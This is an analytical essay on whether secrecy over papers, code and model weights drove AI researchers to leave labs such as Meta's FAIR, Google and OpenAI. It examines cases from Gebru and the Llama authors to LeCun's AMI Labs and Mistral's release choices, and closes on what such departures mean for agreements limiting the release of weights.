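If secrecy drove researchers out, we would expect them to have left after their lab restricted its papers, code or weights, and to mention the restriction when they explain why they left, at least once they have another job. We would also expect them to go somewhere that releases more of whatever each of them cared about. Nicholas Carlini, for example, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed but publishes the kind of research Carlini does.

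These signs can mislead. People may cite openness because it is a more flattering reason for leaving than pay, and those who want to stay on good terms with an old employer may not criticise it at all. Still, someone who meets all three conditions probably left over openness, and someone who meets none probably didn't.

| Who | Left | Reason given | Other reported reasons | Next employer and what it releases |
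|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google | December 2020 | Says Google fired her over a paper | Google says she resigned | Her own non-profit institute: papers |
| 11 of the 14 Llama authors, Meta | 2023 to 2025 | No shared reason | Computing power, pressure to build products | Five at Mistral (many open weights), six elsewhere (mixed) |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish | None | His own non-profit: papers |
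| Nicholas Carlini, Google DeepMind | 2025 | Obstacles to publishing | None | Anthropic: safety papers, closed weights |
| Joelle Pineau, Meta | May 2025 | To make space for others | FAIR's decline | Cohere: some weights, mostly for non-commercial use |
| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI | September 2025 | Research turning into advocacy | Reluctance to publish bad news | METR, a non-profit: papers and code |
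| Yann LeCun, Meta | End of 2025 | To build a different kind of AI | New boss, publication review, funding, politics | AMI Labs: promises papers and some open tools |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | March 2026 | None | Reorganisation | None announced at the time |
| Jiahui Yu, Meta | August 2026 | To work on a neglected problem | None | His own company: plans undisclosed |
| Andrew Tulloch, Meta | September 2026 | None | Unclear | None announced at the time |

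### The Llama authors and the founders of Mistral

Eleven of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper, published in February 2023, had left Meta by May 2025. Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent* lists their departure dates and current employers, taken from LinkedIn. The 11 had stayed at Meta for about five and a half years on average, so they didn't change jobs habitually.

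The extra review of FAIR's papers cannot have caused these departures, because Meta introduced it in autumn 2025, after all 11 had left. Eight left in 2023, two in 2024 and the last in February 2025. When most of them left, Meta was one of the most open large labs in the world and was becoming more open with weights, releasing Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023. Fortune (2025) reports that more than half the authors had left within six months of the paper, though by Business Insider's dates it was exactly half.

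Their later employers don't suggest a shared wish for openness either. Five were at Mistral, a Paris company that releases the weights of many of its models, and one was at Kyutai, a non-profit lab in the same city that publishes its research and model weights. Three were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, which kept their best models closed. The other two had gone to Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that had yet to release a model. Its first, Inkling, was aimed at companies that want to customise their AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Some of these jobs were not the researchers' first after Meta. Edouard Grave, for example, left nine months before Kyutai was founded in November 2023.

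A lack of computing power was a more immediate grievance. Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention* describes this shortage at FAIR, along with growing pressure to work on products after ChatGPT appeared. That pressure is related to secrecy, because a lab that builds products has more to hide. But a researcher who dislikes being told what to work on might be happy to work in secret on their own project.

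Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two of the Llama authors, are the closest example of researchers leaving Meta for the sake of openness. They founded Mistral in spring 2023 with Arthur Mensch, a DeepMind researcher, and made downloadable weights its main attraction. Mensch has said in interviews that the leading labs' retreat from publishing in about 2022 disappointed him and was one reason he started the company. This explains leaving DeepMind better than leaving Meta. Lample and Lacroix also had a financial reason to go, since they would own a large part of a company that raised €105 million before it had a product.

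Other senior people left Meta while it was at its most open. Fortune (2024) reported that at least three high-level AI staff had left within a few weeks to start something of their own, about two months after Mark Zuckerberg promised to open source AGI. One of them, Erik Meijer, had turned down "stellar offers" from leading AI companies.

Company-wide retention figures also suggest that openness does little to keep staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire calculated in 2025 that Anthropic kept about 80% of its new staff for at least two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Meta ranked last even though it was the only one of the four that released the weights of its best models. The companies differ in many other ways, such as how fast their shares were rising, and the figures don't separate scientists from other staff. But Meta would probably have kept more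 of its staff if openness were a powerful reason to stay.

### Pineau's departure

Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May. She wrote in a post that it was time "to create space for others to pursue the work", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025). Heise's *Head of AI research leaves Meta* found her reason unclear.

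Pineau had been the public face of Meta's openness, but she left before Zuckerberg announced a more selective policy in July, so her departure does not appear to have been a protest against it. In August, Hemmadi (2025) reported that Cohere had made Pineau its chief AI officer. Cohere let people download many of its models at the time, but mostly for non-commercial use, whereas most companies could build products on Llama for free.

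FAIR's loss of status is a more likely reason. Hemmadi (2025), in *Star Montreal AI researcher Pineau exiting Meta*, notes that Meta had moved the lab into its product organisation the year before. Former employees told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death", and at least eight of its top researchers had left within a year. Pineau may have foreseen that Meta would become less open and left before it did. If so, the test would miss her, because it only detects reactions to changes that have already happened.

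At the time, LeCun rejected the view that FAIR was dying, calling the departures a "new beginning," according to Fortune (2025). He was still the lab's most senior scientist and presumably wanted to keep recruiting, so he could hardly have agreed. Seven months later, he announced that he was leaving too.

### LeCun's many reasons

LeCun told colleagues he was leaving Meta in a memo on 19 November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). The timing fits the test, because the dispute over the review of FAIR's papers had begun that autumn.

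LeCun's own explanations fit this account less well. In his public post, which The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* summarises, he said he wanted to continue his research on AI that understands the physical world, and that working independently would let him apply it in industries outside Meta's business. He thanked Zuckerberg and said that Meta would be a partner in the new company. He didn't mention the publication review, but this means little, because a departing executive who hopes to work with his old employer has good reason to be polite.

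LeCun was much less polite in a later interview with the Financial Times. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that Meta had "fudged" Llama 4's test results and that Alexandr Wang, his new boss, had no experience of research. LeCun had reported to Meta's chief product officer until the reorganisation put him under Wang (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun*). He also called large language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and said that staying had become "politically difficult". The Decoder's account doesn't mention the publication review, though the interview would have been an obvious time for LeCun to bring it up if it had been his main grievance.

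He did complain about one restriction on what he could say. He thought many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop telling the world that language models were a dead end, and he said his integrity as a scientist wouldn't let him. This is close to a complaint about openness, but Meta's managers would have had a business reason to mind a senior employee disparaging their main product even if they had approved every paper he wrote.

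The publication review probably made it easier for LeCun to leave Meta, but it's unlikely to have been the deciding reason. Without it, he would still have worked under Wang at a company that was spending billions on technology he had no faith in, and he would probably have left anyway. The Decoder also cites insiders who say he was thinking of leaving in mid-2025, before the review became an issue. He might well have stayed and complained about the review if Meta had given him a large budget and his old boss back.

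LeCun has since explained his move mainly as a scientific disagreement. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that, at a talk in Paris in July, he explained it by arguing that language models would not lead to real intelligence. People tend to give neater accounts of their motives afterwards, and this one also suits someone promoting a new company.

### Resignations over papers at Google and OpenAI

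Some researchers at other labs left in disputes more clearly about publishing. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, co-wrote a paper with colleagues and academics about the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave.

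Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and had reached reviewers only a day before the deadline. Gebru's supporters replied that Google rarely enforced its two-week review rule. On either account, the conflict began when Google blocked a paper. Gebru later founded a research institute where no company could block publication.

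Carlini's move five years later is a simpler case, because both sides agree that it was voluntary and Carlini explained it in writing. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI's prominence had made it hard to publish on every topic he thought important, though he accepted that a company could reasonably set some limits. Tom Cunningham, an OpenAI economist, left the following September. In a parting message that Wired later reported, he wrote that the economic research team faced a tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Wired's sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy and that at least one other member of the team had left partly for this reason. OpenAI disputed that account.

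All four meet most of the test, but none was mainly trying to publish better ways to build a chatbot. Gebru, Brundage and Cunningham studied AI's effects on society, and Carlini looks for security flaws. Their papers could embarrass an employer but would seldom help a competitor copy its products.

Their work also needs little computing power compared with training a leading model. An economist can move to a non-profit and continue with a laptop and some data, but a scientist who trains very large models would have to give up that research. This is probably why resignations over publishing are easier to find among people who study AI's harms. Scientists who build the models may dislike secrecy just as much but have nowhere to go where they could do the same work and publish it.

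### The head of Qwen

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Qwen and the person most associated with Alibaba's open models, announced his resignation in March 2026 in a one-line post that gave no reason. A colleague publicly suggested that he had not chosen to leave, and Chinese media linked his departure to a reorganisation that would have reduced his control over the team.

Alibaba had already kept some of its strongest models closed when Lin left, so the timing is consistent with a protest against secrecy. If he did leave in protest, he was too quiet about it to put any pressure on the company. Lin probably wasn't the one keeping Alibaba open, since its chief executive told staff that it would continue to release open models, and it released a flagship model's weights that August.

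### People who did not choose to go

In October 2025, shortly after the dispute over the publication review began, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that those laid off included some senior FAIR directors. One of them, Yuandong Tian, announced his own layoff. Departures from FAIR would therefore have risen just after Meta restricted publication, even if nobody had resigned over the restrictions.

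The dismissed staff are a useful comparison group because their next jobs show where FAIR researchers go when they have not chosen to leave. Suppose 40% of them found work at labs that publish freely. If the same share of those who resigned went to such labs, we could learn nothing from their destinations about why they left. If 80% did, openness would look much more important. Nobody has published this comparison, and even a careful one would be rough, since people who resign usually have a job waiting and dismissed staff may have to take what they can find.

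The cuts may also have made those who stayed less willing to object, because Meta had just shown that it would dismiss senior scientists at FAIR. Meta said it wanted smaller teams that could make decisions faster, and there is no evidence that it chose people for their views on publishing.

### Recruits whom Meta paid the most

The researchers Meta hired for its new superintelligence lab are a different comparison group, because they had little reason to expect openness. If they left as readily as FAIR's scientists did, secrecy can't fully explain FAIR's losses.

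Several did leave quickly. EMARKETER's *Meta's AI brain drain raises retention concerns* reports that some recruits from OpenAI went back within weeks, and that long-serving staff may have left because they resented the newcomers' pay. Jiahui Yu, who had come from OpenAI to help set up the lab's core team, resigned in August 2026 after 14 months. According to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), Yu was probably among the recruits with packages worth around $100 million. Yu said he wanted to start a company to work on something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring, but didn't say what it was. Two other researchers, Ruoming Pang and Pengchuan Zhang, had already gone to OpenAI, whose flagship models were also closed.

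Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid employees in the technology industry, followed in September. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, says his reason was unclear but he had waited until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant. Albergotti calls these models open source, although the small Muse Glimmer was the only Muse language model with downloadable weights at that point. Meta was becoming more open with weights when Yu and Tulloch left, so a change towards secrecy can't have been why they left.

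Leading researchers elsewhere were moving just as often. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month. Its list of reasons for such moves includes pay, shares, computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to pursue one's own technical approach, but not freedom to publish. Some researchers also expect AI to automate much of their work soon, and want to earn as much as they can while they are still scarce.

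Meta was able to replace the researchers who left. In August 2026 it hired Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and then returned to OpenAI (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Managers who see star researchers leave both open and closed labs have little reason to think openness would have kept them.

### People who left because they wanted more caution

Some of the best-known researchers to resign on principle thought their lab was moving too fast. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He later argued strongly against releasing the weights of large models. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI partly over safety.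 Anthropic had never released the weights of its Claude models.

Leike moved from one closed lab to another because he cared about something other than openness, so the move doesn't show that he lacked principles. A scientist with equally strong principles might object both to blocking a paper and to releasing a model, and leave a lab over either.

Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 is better evidence of principle than most resignations, because it put a lot of money at risk. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said that it would not take anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise.

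In this case, former employees did change OpenAI's policy, but they needed publicity to do it. OpenAI also gave up much less by conceding than a lab does when it publishes useful research.

### What Mistral released

Researchers who leave and found their own company no longer need a manager's permission to publish, but they do have to convince investors, who expect a return. Mistral has faced this pressure for longer than most such companies.

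Mistral released its first model in September 2023 and a larger one that December, both under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but kept the training data private. In February 2024 it launched a flagship model, Mistral Large, with closed weights. It sold access to the model and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day. That July it released the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research but required companies to pay for commercial use. It kept the weights of Mistral Medium 3 closed when it launched that model in May 2025, then released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December.

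Mistral's founders did not need anyone's permission to release Mistral Large openly, but they chose to sell it. This resembles the policies of Meta and Alibaba, where openness advocates never had full control. The founders' views on openness may not have changed. They had to pay for staff and computing, and they faced the same risk of being undercut as any lab that sells access to an open model.

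Their convictions may have had a small effect. Mistral released more of its strong models than OpenAI or Anthropic did, and went back to a fully permissive licence for a flagship, which Meta did not do for Muse Spark Open. But Mistral also had commercial reasons. By December 2025 companies could download excellent Chinese models for free, so few would have paid for a closed model that was no better. Many of Mistral's customers are European firms and governments that want to run AI on their own machines, and open weights help Mistral sell them the support they need.

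### What AMI Labs has promised

LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI), has raised about $1 billion to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data and are supposed to predict what will happen in the physical world. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who used to run a medical software company, is chief executive. LeCun said he planned to continue the work with colleagues from FAIR and New York University. Michael Rabbat, formerly of FAIR, is one of the company's vice-presidents.

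According to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, AMI plans to publish research and contribute open tools while also selling licenses to its products. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that AMI will open-source some of its technology. AMI is promising much less openness than LeCun's policy at FAIR did, but it is more honest about the conflict that Meta eventually ran into, because it says from the start that it will keep part of its work for sale.

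For now, AMI gives up little by being open. FutureSearch cites the company as saying in April 2026 that it did not expect to have a saleable product for about five years. Until then, its papers can attract scientists without putting sales at risk. FAIR was in roughly the same situation when LeCun set its policy in 2013. AMI's openness will be much stronger evidence if the company stays open after releasing its first product.

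AMI's investors will have a strong interest in what happens then. Fortune (2026) puts AMI's value at $3.5 billion before the new money, so the investors' $1 billion bought about 22% of the company. To make ten times their money, they need AMI to be worth around $45 billion, or more if it sells further shares. A company that publishes everything could conceivably be worth that much, but it would need something else that rivals could not copy, such as customers' data or a large lead in manufacturing.

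AMI is already secretive about its business. Rabbat said at a conference in September 2026 that the company was in a research and building phase and was not discussing its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Begeek's *World models* (2026) adds that even the partners and suppliers of such companies sometimes don't know what the companies are working on, apparently because the companies fear that rivals would copy them or get there first. A company can hide its business plan and still practice open science, since LeCun's standard of reproducibility has never applied to sales strategy. But the same worry about rivals made Google and Meta more careful about publishing papers.

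### What leaving changed

As far as outsiders can tell, LeCun's departure did not lead Meta to drop its publication review. When Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, the reasons it gave were unrelated to the scientists it had lost.

After Gebru left, more than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and in February 2021 the company promised to change how it reviewed papers. The protest may have helped some researchers for a while, but two years later Google began to give its product teams first use of new findings. Gebru and her co-authors published the blocked paper at an academic conference in March 2021, but they won no lasting change in the rules that had held it back.

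A lab may even benefit when a scientist who publishes openly leaves. Heise's *World model instead of LLM* reports that Meta did not invest in AMI but was discussing a collaboration, and that LeCun could imagine AMI's models running the assistant in Meta's smart glasses. Meta can read anything AMI publishes for free, so it gets some of the benefit of LeCun's research while other people pay his salary. It can also keep its own papers under review.

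Researchers' departures have had a larger effect on who does open work. Two of Llama's authors helped create a European company whose models competed with Llama. LeCun also advises Project Tapestry, through which AI Alliance members hope to build open models together and share control of them. Meta, then still the leading advocate of open weights, helped found that alliance in 2023. People who think openness is good for science can reasonably count these departures as a success, since the work continued after the original lab lost interest.

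The same movement makes it harder to limit releases, which matters if the weights of some future model will be too dangerous to publish. A single developer can defeat an agreement among all the others by releasing such a model, because nobody can recall the weights. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, three developers would all keep to it about 73% of the time, but eight would do so only about 43%.

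The real risk grows more slowly than that, because most new firms can't afford to train a model as capable as the best. AMI isn't building language models, and Mistral's have usually been some way behind the leaders. An agreement might only have to cover companies with enough computing power to train dangerously capable models. But training such models gets cheaper every year, and researchers who leave take much of what they know about it with them.

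Departing researchers also take their work to other countries. Mistral, Kyutai and AMI are based in Paris and Cohere in Toronto, so an American law on releasing weights that would have applied to these researchers at Meta might not apply to them now. Anyone negotiating rules on releasing weights would also have to include those companies or their governments, and some of the people they negotiated with would have left their last job because they wanted to release more.
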